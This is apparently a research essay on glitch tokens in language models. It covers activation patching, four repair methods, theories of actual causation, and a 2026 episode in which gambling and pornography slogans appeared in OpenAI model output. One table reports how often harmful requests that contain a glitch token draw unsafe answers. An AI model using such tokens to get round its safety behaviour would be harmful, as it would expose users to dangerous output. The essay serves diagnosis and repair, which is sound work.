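A successful repair doesn't necessarily show what caused the failure. Suppose a token enters a model as the number *e* = 0.1, a layer multiplies it by *w* = 2, and the model answers correctly only if the result is 2. The result is 0.2, so the model fails. Raising *e* to 1, raising *w* to 20, or adding 1.8 to the result would each fix this, so we can't identify the wrong number from the success of any one change. We need other evidence. For example, if every other token has a value near 1 and the layer handles them all correctly,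 that suggests *e* is wrong.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching is a more controlled intervention. It copies internal values from a run that works into a run that fails, and measures how much of the correct behaviour returns. The copied value is usually the running vector that the model keeps at each position in the text, to which every layer adds its result.

This example compares "rastructure", one of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, with "restaurant", which we assume is a single token that the model handles well. Both start with "r", so a question about the first letter has the same right answer for both. The numbers below are invented.

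1. **Clean run.** The researcher asks for the first letter of "restaurant" and saves the running vector at every layer and position. The model scores "r" 4 points above "s".
2. **Failing run.** The same question about "rastructure" gets the answer "s", which scores 2 points above "r". The lead of the right answer is therefore −2.
3. **Patched run.** The researcher repeats the failing run, but after layer 10 replaces the vector at the position of "rastructure" with the one saved from "restaurant". The later layers then work as usual.
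4. **Measured recovery.** The lead of the right answer is now 2.5. The recovery is the share of the gap that the copied value closed:

*R* = (*d*_patched − *d*_failing) / (*d*_clean − *d*_failing) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for other layers and positions. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) points out that positions before the token aren't worth testing. Each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, so both runs have the same values there.

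Two of the results are certain in advance. The prompts differ in only one token, so copying that token's input embedding from the clean run into the failing run makes the runs identical, and the recovery is 1. Copying the final vector at the last position also gives 1, because the model calculates its scores from that vector. Complete recovery from copying the embedding therefore doesn't show that the embedding is at fault, since the result would be the same if the embedding were sound and layer 5 processed it incorrectly.

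The layers in between are more informative. If the recovery at the token's position stays high up to layer 15 and then falls, later positions have probably received the relevant information from the token by that layer. Researchers can also copy the output of one attention or MLP part instead of the whole running vector. If the embedding is good but a single part mishandles it, restoring that part's output should remove most of the failure. If the embedding is bad, many parts will probably give slightly wrong outputs, and restoring any one of them should help only a little.

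A high recovery in the middle of the model supports only the claim that a different value at that place is enough to change the answer to this prompt, with the rest of the model as it is. It doesn't show that the original value, or the part of the model that produced it, was defective.

### How the comparison can mislead

The vector copied from "restaurant" carries information about that word, so when the answer changes to "r", the model may be giving the first letter of "restaurant" rather than "rastructure". To check, the researcher can copy a vector from a normal token that begins with "b". If the answer changes to "b", the researcher has found where the model stores the token's identity but hasn't repaired its reading of "rastructure". The problem is worse in a repetition task, where a successful patch would probably make the model repeat "restaurant".

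A better comparison is the same string split into ordinary tokens, because the right answer is then the same in every task. However, the split string takes up several positions instead of one. The researcher could copy the vector from the last piece, which can include information from the earlier pieces, but that vector may not contain everything the model needs.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), which studies false answers in general, avoids the problem by comparing a correct run and a false run of the same prompt. It copies values from each run into the other to test whether a value from the correct run fixes the false answer and whether a value from the false run spoils the correct one. It also includes controls that test whether any correct-looking value, or any change at all, would have the same effect. The second control would be important for a glitch token with a fixed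 wrong answer, such as "distribute", since almost any disturbance might change that answer. The same-prompt design only suits tokens that the model sometimes handles correctly.

Other studies create the failing run artificially. According to *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Meng and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the embeddings of the words they were studying. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* instead replaces some tokens with others. Noise is an especially poor choice for studying glitch tokens, because a normal embedding with enough noise may act like a barely trained one. A LessWrong post, *nokens a potential method of investigating glitch tokens*, proposes using such artificial embeddings for research. Its author expects random points in the embedding space to produce glitch-like behaviour, but had not tested the idea.

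Backup pathways cause a different kind of error. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that researchers who use patching normally assume they can change hidden states one at a time, since testing every combination would take too much computation. Suppose two parts of the model each add 3 points to the right answer's lead, and everything else subtracts 2. The lead is 4 in the clean run and −2 if neither part responds to the glitch token.

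| Test | Lead of the right answer | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Restore part A in the failing run | +1, correct | A was the fault |
| Restore part B in the failing run | +1, correct | B was the fault |
| Switch off part A in the clean run | +1, correct | A doesn't matter |
| Switch off part B in the clean run | +1, correct | B doesn't matter |
| Switch off both in the clean run | −2, wrong | A and B matter together |

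Restoring either part alone repairs the answer, so neither part is necessary. If everything else subtracted 4 points instead of 2, restoring either part alone would leave the lead at −1, and testing the parts one at a time would find no repair.

A literature search found no study that applies activation patching to glitch tokens, although one may exist. The closest evidence comes from four methods for repairing these tokens. Each method changes the model or its input in a different place, and their developers tested the methods on thousands of tokens.

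### Three repairs inside the model

GlitchProber, the detector described earlier, also corrects values in the model's later layers. Zhang and colleagues used a random 10% of the normal tokens to look for two groups of neurons, which are individual values inside an MLP. Neurons in the first group were above a threshold for more than 99% of these tokens, and neurons in the second never exceeded it. When a glitch token appears, GlitchProber adds β to each neuron in the first group and divides each neuron in the second by α. It calculates β and α from the average differences between glitch tokens and normal ones.

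Zhang and colleagues applied the correction to layers 19 to 28 of Llama-2-7b-chat. Glitch and normal tokens also differed greatly in the last few layers, but changing values very close to the output made the repair less effective. A large difference in a layer does not necessarily mean the fault is there, because an error that enters with the embedding can grow from layer to layer and be largest far from its source.

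On average, GlitchProber repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens in five models. A cruder version, with β fixed at 1.5 and α at 4, repaired 36.79%. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the cruder version did almost as well as the full one, repairing 59.22% compared with 62.58%. The cruder version makes the same adjustment for every glitch token, so the adjustment carries no information about which token the model has received. If the model then repeats the token correctly, it must have got the token's identity from the embedding, so that embedding can't have been blank.

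Many of these tokens may not have been badly damaged. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) supplied the opening words of the answer and counted 4,743 failures in this model, compared with 6,425 for the bare request that Zhang and colleagues used. Fan and colleagues had first removed 229 unusable tokens, which explains only a small part of the difference. GlitchProber's adjustment may therefore have partly done what a clearer prompt would do.

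GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in the same paper as GlitchQuiz, changes the embedding itself and needs no training. It mixes the glitch token's embedding *e* with those of between one and ten normal neighbours. If *ē* is the neighbours' average, such a mix has the form

*e*′ = (1 − *a*)*e* + *aē*

GlitchEdit mixes a token's embedding with the average of its neighbours' embeddings. It tries values of the mixing weight *a* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, keeps a mix that improves the model's behaviour, and otherwise leaves the embedding unchanged. Mixing in the average can move the vector into a region that the later layers handle well, but the average is unlikely to encode the exact spelling of "rastructure". If the model can spell the token after the edit, the original vector probably still held part of that information.

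In models that use one table for input and output embeddings, editing a token's input embedding also changes the token's output score, so either change could explain a successful repair.

GlitchCleaner, by Fan and colleagues, adds a small trained branch beside the existing weights. For a weight matrix *W* in an MLP, the model uses

*W*′ = *W* + λ(α/*r*)*AB*

where *A* and *B* are narrow matrices and *r* is their shared inner dimension, here 4. This α is a scaling constant, also 4, and has nothing to do with GlitchProber's. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a token on the list of known glitch tokens and 0 otherwise. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the branches sit beside two matrices in each of ten layers. Each matrix connects 4,096 values to 11,008, so the branches add 20 × 4 × (4,096 + 11,008), or about 1.2 million, trainable numbers to a model with 6.7 billion.

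Fan and colleagues trained the branches on requests to repeat the glitch tokens, paired with the correct answers. The repaired models then repeated 86.88% of the tokens on average. But the researchers do not describe a separate set of test tokens, so the result shows only that the branches can learn the right answers for tokens they were trained on. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the branches have about 250 trainable numbers per glitch token, while picking out one entry in a 32,000-token vocabulary takes only 15 bits. The repaired models may therefore have memorised the answers, in which case they would not have to get them from the embedding.

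Fan and colleagues regard glitch tokens as essentially untrained, and suggest that this is why training on them works. Their result fits this explanation, but training a model on the correct answers should also work if the later layers were at fault, so their result doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

### Deleting merge rules

The fourth repair, GlitchPatch, began with the simpler idea of stopping the tokenizer from producing defective tokens, so that the model would receive the same strings in smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues tested this in their 2026 *GlitchPatch* paper by deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token in two models.

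| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% (about 8,100) | 40.73% (about 12,000) |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% (about 10,300) | 6.48% (about 14,200) |
| Share of vocabulary that fails, before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Share of vocabulary that fails, after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

The deletions broke more tokens than they fixed, because many glitch tokens are used to build longer, normal ones. Without the rule for "rastructure", for example, Qwen's tokenizer can no longer build "Infrastructure". It splits the word into three tokens, and the model fails on a word it used to handle.

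Deleting rules one step further back in the merge history lowered the share of tokens fixed to 33.14% in Llama but raised it to 44.23% in Qwen, and it did more damage to normal tokens in both.

The experiment also shows that a repair can work without changing the part that caused the failure. The model failed on "infrastructure" after the deletion, although nobody had changed the word's embedding or any other weight. Someone who didn't know about the tokenizer change could have repaired the failure by training the model on the new three-token sequence.

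### How GlitchPatch finds a replacement

GlitchPatch doesn't change the merge rules, so "Infrastructure" keeps its single token. After tokenization, it looks up each token ID in a table of known glitch tokens and replaces any match with a sequence of normal tokens for the same bytes. The model's weights stay the same.

To build the table, it treats the places between a token's bytes as points on a line, and every normal vocabulary entry that matches a stretch of the string as a link between two points. Any route from the start to the end is a possible replacement. In the toy vocabulary from the beginning, "otel" has three such routes: o-t-e-l, ot-e-l and ote-l. A real vocabulary also contains pieces that played no part in building the token. Excluding them by limiting the search to the token's own merge history lowered the share of fixed tokens in Qwen3.8-27B from 87.50% to 73.82%.

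A long token can have a great many routes, so GlitchPatch ranks them by how often the model fails on each piece and on each pair of neighbouring pieces. It keeps the best eight, tests them in full prompts, and discards any that fails one of three basic checks. It then compares the survivors with the original token on 12 further questions:

*U* = *N*_fix/12 − 2*N*_reg/*m*₊ − 0.02Δ/8

Here *N*_fix is the number of failed questions the replacement fixes, *N*_reg is the number of correct answers it spoils, *m*₊ is the number of questions answered correctly with the original token, and Δ is the number of extra tokens. Suppose 6 answers were correct with the original, and a three-token replacement fixes 5 of the others but spoils 1. Then *U* = 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005, or about 0.08, which is just above the minimum of 0.05, so the route remains a candidate. If the replacement had spoiled 2, GlitchPatch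 would have rejected it.

GlitchPatch then tests the candidate with the highest *U* on four new questions and adds it to the table only if it passes all four. Otherwise, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the next candidate, which makes it less likely to accept a candidate that passed by luck.

GlitchPatch corrected the earlier error in which a model called the icon library "fortawesome" a game about building forts. It sends the string to the model in ordinary pieces without adding a space, and the model then describes the icon library. Information about the library was therefore already in the model, but the single token didn't retrieve it. The wrong answer still involved forts, which again suggests that the token's embedding is poor rather than empty.

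Splitting the string arbitrarily is much less effective than GlitchPatch, which fixed 85% to 89% of cases in three models. In the same models, Tang and colleagues fixed 38% to 44% when they replaced only the glitch tokens with their immediate merge parts, and 48% to 54% when they used single characters or bytes, even with no limit on the number of tokens. If the defective entry were the only problem, we might expect almost any sequence of normal tokens to fix it. Models evidently also have trouble with unusual splits, so a failure that remains after a split doesn't rule out the original token as a cause.

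### Comparing the four repairs

Tang and colleagues tested all four methods on ten open models. They counted a token as fixed only if the model then passed the repetition, spelling and length tasks. They also tried other tasks, as well as harmful requests that contained a glitch token.

| Average result | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
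| Place of the change | – | values in later layers | embedding | branch beside later weights | input tokens |
| Glitch tokens fixed, ten models | – | 24.63% | 58.39% | 70.73% | 85.10% |
| Repair rate in the method's own paper | – | 50.06% | – | 86.88% | 85.10% |
| Correct answers in other tasks, five models | 45.2% | 46.8% | 51.9% | 57.9% | 67.8% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, three models | 23.4% | 21.2% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 6.1% |

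GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner do much worse here than in their developers' own tests. The definition could be one reason, since both of those averages count only repetition. But when Tang and colleagues limited their list to tokens that fail repetition, the rates fell slightly further, to 22.9% and 68.3%. They don't make clear whether a token on the shorter list still had to pass all three tasks to count as fixed, so the definition could still explain part of the gap.

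The choice of models is another possible reason. Zhang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues reported averages for the same five models, which have 2.5 to 7.7 billion parameters, and none of these is among the ten in the later comparison. However, Fan and colleagues also tried GlitchCleaner on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repaired 95.09% of glitch tokens, while Tang and colleagues repaired 68.07% with the same method on the same model. Most of that difference must therefore come from the list of tokens, the prompts, the tasks or how each team trained the branches.

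Each team also had a stake in the result, and its own method performed best in its comparison. Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's repair figures from the original paper instead of measuring them again. Tang and colleagues did run the rival methods, with settings close to the published ones, but they developed both GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch. GlitchPatch also selects its replacements using questions about repetition, spelling and length, the same three abilities that the final test measures. The final test worded its questions differently, but GlitchProber had no comparable step for fitting its repairs to those abilities.

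The other tasks are therefore a fairer test, and GlitchPatch still led on them by about 10 percentage points. Tang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens of ordinary text after a glitch token, which are identical with and without the repair. GlitchPatch reduced the prediction error by 3.8% on average, compared with 2.2% for GlitchCleaner. This suggests that the pieces give the model more usable information than the single token.

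GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens in any of the ten models, but this result was certain because it never changes a prompt without a listed glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no replacement, mostly because they were already single bytes or other basic units. GlitchPatch also can't fix a token that a model writes unprompted, like "goblin", because it changes only the input.

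### Why success doesn't locate the fault

The four methods act on the input tokens, the embedding, the weights of later layers and the values that those layers produce. Each repairs a substantial number of tokens. This shows that a change in any of these places can be enough to repair a token, but it doesn't prove that the changed part was at fault. Many of these tokens could have faults in several places at once, though the results don't require it.

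The same calculation works for vectors. Suppose a layer turns the embedding *e* into *We*, but the rest of the model needs the vector *y* to answer correctly. Adding *y* − *We* to the layer's output supplies it. So does replacing the weights with

*W* + (*y* − *We*)*e*ᵀ/|*e*|²

because multiplying this matrix by *e* gives exactly *y*. Often, a suitable change to *e* will work too. For a single token, then, a researcher can nearly always find a repair in the layer's weights or in its output, even if the embedding is the only thing wrong. The added matrix is a simpler version of GlitchCleaner's branch, with *r* = 1.

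Ranking the repair rates doesn't locate the fault either. GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit, but it had over a million trainable parameters in a model the size of Llama-2-7b-chat, whereas GlitchEdit chose from about a hundred mixtures per token. A better method of editing embeddings might fix more tokens than GlitchCleaner. The ranking also depends on the type of failure. GlitchEdit was clearly better than GlitchCleaner at preventing unsafe answers, and in its developers' earlier tests it had reduced them from 96.36% to 2.87%. If the ranking located the fault, the fault would be in the embedding for harmful requests and in the later layers for spelling requests, which makes little sense.

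GlitchPatch supports a somewhat stronger conclusion than the others because it changes only the tokens, leaving the weights, text and question the same. For the tokens it repairs, the single vocabulary entry was therefore part of the trigger, and the later layers can handle the same string when it is encoded as different tokens. The remaining explanations are a poor embedding or later layers that respond badly to that particular embedding.

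Even this needs a control, because some ways of splitting a string may make a task easier whether or not the original token was defective. For example, shorter pieces could make letters easier to count, and Tang and colleagues' counts imply that GlitchPatch fixed about 90% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B that failed only the length task. Running the same search on long strings that already consist of several normal tokens would show how much of the improvement comes from making the task easier. If the search helps those strings just as often, it is not mainly repairing bad entries.

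### A result that would favour the embedding

If a poor input embedding causes the fault, giving that embedding the training it missed should fix the problem. Researchers could test this by freezing every other weight and training only the glitch token's input embedding on ordinary sentences that contain the token, with no requests to repeat or describe it. A model with separate input and output tables would be best, since the change could then act only through the input. If the model could repeat the token and answer questions about it after this training, the embedding account would gain strong support, because ordinary exposure would have improved the model's performance on tasks that were not in the training. In OLMo, the tokens with the lowest training counts should also improve the most.

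A version of GlitchCleaner could provide the opposing test if researchers trained its branches on half of the glitch tokens and then switched them on for the other half. The branches couldn't have memorised answers for tokens outside their training set, so success on the second half would mean that those embeddings already held enough information and that the later layers had failed to use it. If the branches repaired only the tokens they were trained on, they were probably supplying information that the embeddings lacked.

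The output embedding can be tested separately by adding a fixed amount, say 5 points, to the glitch token's score at every step, which is easy in most open models. If the model then writes the token when asked to repeat it, but not in answer to other requests, it had identified the token correctly and the low output score was preventing it from writing the token. If it still gives the wrong word, or starts writing the token everywhere, the input embedding and the layers that process it remain more likely causes.

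## Why one anomaly can have several root causes

Researchers can repair many glitch tokens in any of several places, so a successful repair doesn't identify a single root cause, and some failures may not have one. Philosophers and safety researchers have long studied this problem, mostly in accidents and legal cases. Their work helps with a failure that OpenAI's customers reported through much of 2026, in which advertising phrases for Chinese gambling and pornography sites appeared in unrelated output.

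### The but-for test

In law and engineering, people usually test a suspected cause by asking whether the failure would have happened without it. Let *F* = 1 if the failure occurs and *X* = 1 if the suspected cause is present. Then *X* is a but-for cause if both equal 1 and changing only *X* to 0 would also change *F* to 0. Defining a root cause as the fault whose removal prevents the failure relies on this test.

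The test works well when one fault produces the failure and nothing else would have produced it. It is less helpful when the failure needs two conditions together, as with Jang and colleagues' pairs of incomplete tokens. Replacing either token would prevent the failure, so both pass the test, which gives no basis for choosing one as the root cause.

When two conditions are each sufficient to cause an anomaly, the test gives the wrong answer. Suppose a barely trained token has an input embedding that the model can't read and an output score so low that the model can't produce it. Either defect alone would prevent the model from repeating the token.

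| How defects A and B combine | Repair A only | Repair B only | Repair both | Causes by the but-for test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure needs both | works | works | works | A and B |
| Each is sufficient | still fails | still fails | works | neither |

An engineer who retrained only the input embedding would see no improvement, and might discard a change that was half of the solution.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that deals with such cases, which they set out in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). It starts from a structural model, which consists of a list of variables and an equation for how each one depends on the others. For the token above, the equation is that *F* = 1 if *A* = 1 or *B* = 1. In a simpler version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of variables *X* with the values *x* is a cause of the failure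 under three conditions:

1. *X* had the values *x*, and the failure occurred.
2. With some other values for *X*, the failure would not have occurred. Investigators may hold any of the other variables at the values they actually had while making this change.
3. No smaller part of *X* meets these conditions.

Changing *A* alone doesn't prevent the repetition failure, whether or not *B* is held at 1, but changing both does. The cause is therefore the pair, and each defect is part of it. The 2005 version also lets investigators set *B* to a value it didn't have, within limits, which makes each defect a cause by itself. Either version is better than the but-for test, which identifies no cause.

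Chockler and Halpern (2004) measured a condition's degree of responsibility for a failure as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing that condition would prevent the failure. Two defects each score 1/2 if either alone would cause the failure (*k* = 1), and each score 1 if the failure needs both (*k* = 0). In the second case the scores add up to 2, so they can't be shares of a total, and it makes no sense to say that a tokenizer was responsible for 60% of a failure that also needed a software bug.

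Under the definition, investigators choose the variables and how to describe the failure, and both choices can change the result. Suppose a chat title ends with a gambling slogan. If the failure is described as "the title contains an advertisement", having such slogans in the vocabulary may well be a cause. If it is described as "the title contains stray text", having them may not be a cause, because the model might have written some other stray string instead.

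### Failures that need several faults

The physician Richard Cook, who studied accidents in medicine, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that looking for a single root cause is a mistake. Hospitals and power stations have many safeguards, so it usually takes several small faults together to cause a disaster. These systems always contain some hidden faults, because removing them all would cost too much and every change introduces new ones. In Cook's view, people name one root cause mainly because they want something definite to blame.

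Anthropic's compiler bug, which a workaround hid for months, fits this description well. " SolidGoldMagikarp" does not, because no safeguard stood between the badly trained vocabulary entry and the user, and an ordinary request was enough to produce the failure. Cook's essay relies more on experience than on counts of accidents. Because it concerns systems with many defences, it is a better guide to a commercial service than to a bare model.

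Engineers can argue that they need to find only one cause they can act on. If a failure needs three conditions, removing any one of them stops it, so it makes sense to remove the easiest one. Which one is easiest depends on who is fixing the failure, because a customer can change the settings of a request, but only the company can change the vocabulary.

This rule is good for stopping a failure quickly, but it can leave in place a fault that causes another failure later, as Anthropic's workaround did. It also works only when the failure needs all of its conditions together. If either of two faults can cause the failure on its own, fixing only the easier one will not prevent it.

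### Gambling advertisements in OpenAI's output

The fullest account of the 2026 advertisements is *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 about why ChatGPT keeps putting pornographic and gambling advertisements in its titles. It relies largely on posts in developer forums, some of which include dates or logs.

The earliest dated report is *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens*, a forum post about a telephone assistant. On 23 January, GPT-5.2 wrote a valid command to save a caller's number and then added "乐盈", two Chinese characters unrelated to the call. *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, where Ryan_Rosztoczy1 described gambling phrases in messages and code from OpenAI's Codex, became the main discussion of the problem.

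| Date in 2026 | Product | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | GPT-5.2, API | Stray Chinese after a valid command | The user's report |
| February | GPT-5.2 chat model, API | Gambling phrases instead of a tool call | 爱范儿 |
| 20 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | A lottery phrase in a broken tool call after a finished answer | Time-stamped log |
| April | Resold access to GPT models | Chinese developers joke that the advertisements prove the model is genuine | 爱范儿 |
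| 25 July | – | OpenAI's support staff acknowledge the problem | 爱范儿 |
| Mid-August | ChatGPT | Advertisements in conversation titles | 爱范儿 |
| September | ChatGPT | Fewer in titles, almost none in answers | 爱范儿 |
| 7 October | ChatGPT | Some titles still affected | 爱范儿 |

A tool call is a message in which the model asks software to run a function, for example to edit a file.

爱范儿 dates the first cases to the end of January and attributes them to GPT-5.3. But OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, according to the model's *System Card*, so ordinary customers couldn't have seen the failure in that model in January. The article may have combined two posts, one by Ryan_Rosztoczy1, who opened the discussion without naming a model, and one by the user who later supplied the log of 20 February and named GPT-5.3-Codex. Codex may therefore have produced advertisements in January with an older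 model, but no dated log confirms it.

OpenAI has confirmed very little. In the forum discussion, its support account agreed that the Chinese characters were visible in the log and later asked for request IDs. On 25 July, 爱范儿 reports, support staff said they knew about the problem and expected a future model update to solve it. OpenAI gave no cause either time, so every candidate cause rests on users' logs or on inference from them.

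### What the position of the phrases suggests

The logs are most useful for locating the stray text. In Ryan_Rosztoczy1's log, the model tried to call Codex's file-editing function 12 times in a row. In 9 of these attempts, a foreign phrase appeared between the function's name and the word "json", which specifies the format of the data that follows. Most advertised lotteries or video sites, but some were in Thai.

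In the message format OpenAI published for its open models, a control token goes in that place. Control tokens are special vocabulary entries that mark where the parts of a message begin and end, and users normally don't see them. The advertising phrases seem to have replaced one. This is an inference, because the log contains text without token IDs and OpenAI hasn't said that Codex uses exactly the published format.

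The words around the phrases support this explanation. OpenAI says that function calls normally travel on a channel named "commentary". In the log of 20 February, the Armenian word for "commentary" comes just after the function's name. In Ryan_Rosztoczy1's log, a Telugu word for "comment" is joined to the English letters "ary". In both cases the model seems to have been trying to write the channel's name and to have written part or all of it in another language.

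爱范儿 found similar links in meaning in ChatGPT's titles. A title about filling in one's education ended with the stem of an Armenian word for "level", and a title about drawing comics continued with the Kannada word for "picture". The second title then included some of the model's reasoning, with a reminder to use one to four Chinese words. A user had described the same limit in *ChatGPT Not talking in normal English (conversation titles)* (2023). A third title ended with a run of hash and plus signs. The log of 20 February contains nearly the same run just after a complete answer in Japanese, where a control token should have ended the message.

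From this, 爱范儿 infers that a separate, smaller reasoning model writes the titles and often fails to stop. Other reports are also consistent with a model failing to stop. GPT-5.2 added its stray characters after commands that were already complete. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, a user's scheduled task produced a normal progress report, then some internal-looking data, then words such as "天天彩票" ("daily lottery").

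Failure to end a message or complete a tool call is therefore the best-supported candidate. It covers tool calls, ordinary answers and titles. However, it leaves unexplained why the model did not write the control token. The weights may have given the token too low a score, or the serving software may have excluded it. Either would have its own cause, in the training data or in a software change, and there is no clear basis for calling just one of these causes the root.

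### Weighing the other candidates

**Advertising phrases in the vocabulary.** In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of six experts label every Chinese token of more than two characters in the vocabulary OpenAI's models have used since GPT-4o. The panel classed 773 of these tokens (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 for gambling and 219 for adult content. GPT-4's older vocabulary had none, and DeepSeek-V3's had 17.

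The polluted vocabulary contains advertising phrases such as "天天中彩票" ("win the lottery every day") as single tokens, so the model can produce a whole slogan with one wrong choice. If the phrase were split into several tokens, the model would have to make several wrong choices in a row, each consistent with the last. Without the polluted vocabulary, the advertisements therefore probably would not appear.

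The vocabulary alone can't explain the failure. GPT-4.1 has the same vocabulary, but the developer of the telephone assistant never saw the failure with that model. GPT-4o introduced the vocabulary in May 2024, about 20 months before the earliest dated report. The vocabulary looks like one of Cook's hidden faults, one that didn't cause this failure until something else went wrong. A suspiciousness score would not pick it out, because passing and failing runs use the same vocabulary.

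It also doesn't explain all of the stray text. *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens* lists 21 strings that kept appearing after valid commands, and only four are Chinese. The rest include Thai, Armenian and Georgian words and fragments of code. People are more likely to report a gambling slogan than a stray bracket, so public complaints probably exaggerate the share of advertisements.

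A long context may make the failure more frequent in Codex, but it can't be necessary. The telephone assistant failed after short commands, and ChatGPT writes a title soon after a conversation begins. The user who posted the log of 20 February said that Chinese appeared only in long conversations, but the model was then using about 38,000 of its 258,400 available tokens, or 15%.

In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a customer asked GPT-5.2 to make a tool call and received gambling slogans. The customer had set the maximum number of tool calls to zero and turned off parallel calls in the request. After the customer removed both settings, the failure did not return. The customer said this might be a coincidence and did not report how many normal answers followed, so the failure may have been intermittent and just not recurred.

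The suggestion is still worth testing, because a limit of zero calls conflicts with a request to make one. If the software enforced the limit by blocking a control token, the model would have to write something else. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, a customer with the same failure in GPT-5.4 also had parallel calls switched off, but didn't mention a limit on calls.

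Even if the settings mattered in that case, they are unlikely to explain the titles. The settings would not be enough to cause the failure alone, but they would be a necessary part of one combination that is enough, and other combinations could produce the same failure without them. In 1965, the philosopher J. L. Mackie called this kind of cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Much of what people ordinarily call a cause fits this description.

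GPT-5 was already garbling tool calls in November 2025, without any advertisements. *GPT-5 (API) outputs garbled arguments when streaming tool calls* describes the model filling search queries with meaningless character codes. Switching off parallel calls didn't help, but switching off streaming, which sends an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, reduced the failure to about 1% of requests by one user's estimate. Streaming shouldn't affect which tokens a model chooses, so the improvement suggests a problem in the serving software. But the garbling was inside a call's data, not in place of a control token, so it may have been a different fault.

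**Polluted fine-tuning data.** No log supports one forum user's suggestion that OpenAI fine-tuned its models on text containing these advertisements, and the phrases don't look like a learned habit. The slogans follow finished text and are unrelated to it, whereas OpenAI's models used "goblin" as an English word with a meaning. It is more plausible that OpenAI reused its models' answers as training examples, as it did in the goblin case, and that some broken tool calls may have been among them. That could have carried the failure from GPT-5.2 to later models, but only OpenAI can check.

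**A security breach** is the least likely of the candidates. Several customers wondered whether someone had broken into OpenAI or their own accounts. The customer in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* found no unauthorised access to the account, no Chinese in the system prompt and no web search that could have supplied the text. Those checks can't exclude a breach at OpenAI, but the vocabulary had contained such slogans since 2024, so the model could have produced them without an intruder. A breach also wouldn't easily explain the Armenian words for "commentary" and "level".

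People online also disagree about whether other companies' models do this. Someone replying to the report on scheduled tasks says that Google's Gemini and others have the same problem, while 爱范儿 says that models with clean vocabularies have never had it. Neither gives evidence. A few confirmed cases in a model with a clean vocabulary would show that stray text doesn't depend on OpenAI's vocabulary, even if the advertisements do.

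### Why the model writes phrases it barely learned

Each training step lowers the score of tokens that don't come next, so a slogan that developers filtered out of the training text should be among the last things a model writes. 爱范儿 suggests that such slogans appear anyway because the model treats all the tokens it can't interpret as interchangeable junk, and picks one at random when it fails to stop. Most of these tokens are advertisements, so the result is usually an advertisement.

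Random choice doesn't fit the numbers, so something favours particular vocabulary entries. The open model GPT-OSS-120B has a vocabulary of 201,088 entries that extends the one used for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* flags 9,819 of these entries as likely glitch tokens. Even if they included all 773 of the polluted long tokens, those would make up only 8% of the flagged entries. Random choice also wouldn't explain why one Thai string, meaning "read the full text", appears in reports from three customers, two using GPT-5.2 and one using GPT-5.4. If each report contained 20 strings drawn at random from 10,000, the chance that all three shared at least one would be about 1 in 12,500.

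*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* also shows how unusual the slogans are in the output table of GPT-OSS-120B. Using the strength *Sₖ* of each direction *k* in the table and the part *Uᵥₖ* that entry *v* has in it, the paper calculates

WPS(*v*) = Σₖ *Sₖ* |*Uᵥₖ*|

The average entry has a WPS of 9.95. A dense group of gambling slogans scores about 0.87, close to the 0.63 of reserved entries at the end of the vocabulary. An output embedding can't be longer than its WPS, because the square root of a sum of squares never exceeds the sum of the absolute values. The slogans therefore have very short output embeddings, as we would expect if the model almost never had to write them.

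The over-representation that the same paper infers for Qwen2.5-1.5B is no explanation for OpenAI's advertisements, because the paper found no such clusters in GPT-OSS-120B.

A short output embedding may be part of the explanation. The score *h* · *u* equals |*h*| |*u*| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If *u* is very short, the score stays close to zero in every context. A well-trained word has a longer vector, so its score can fall far below zero where the word doesn't belong.

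Consider a position where only a control token makes sense. Suppose the control token scores 20, each of 100,000 ordinary tokens scores −6 and each of 700 slogans scores −1. At *T* = 1, the slogans together have a probability of about 1 in 1.9 million, so nobody would ever notice them. Now suppose the software blocks the control token. The slogans' share rises to

700*e*⁻¹ / (700*e*⁻¹ + 100,000*e*⁻⁶) ≈ 257.5 / 505.4 ≈ 51%

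Greedy decoding would output a slogan every time. This could happen even though training had lowered the slogans' scores throughout, because the loss depends on how far the right token's score is above the others. Once the right token has nearly all of the probability, the order of the other tokens barely affects the loss, so training does little to correct it.

The example is consistent with the telephone assistant's stray characters, which random sampling can't explain because the assistant ran at temperature zero. But the explanation is untested, and the scores in the example are invented. It assumes that ordinary tokens score well below zero at such positions, which nobody has reported measuring. It also requires another fault to remove the control token or lower its score, so it describes how two conditions could act together rather than a single root cause.

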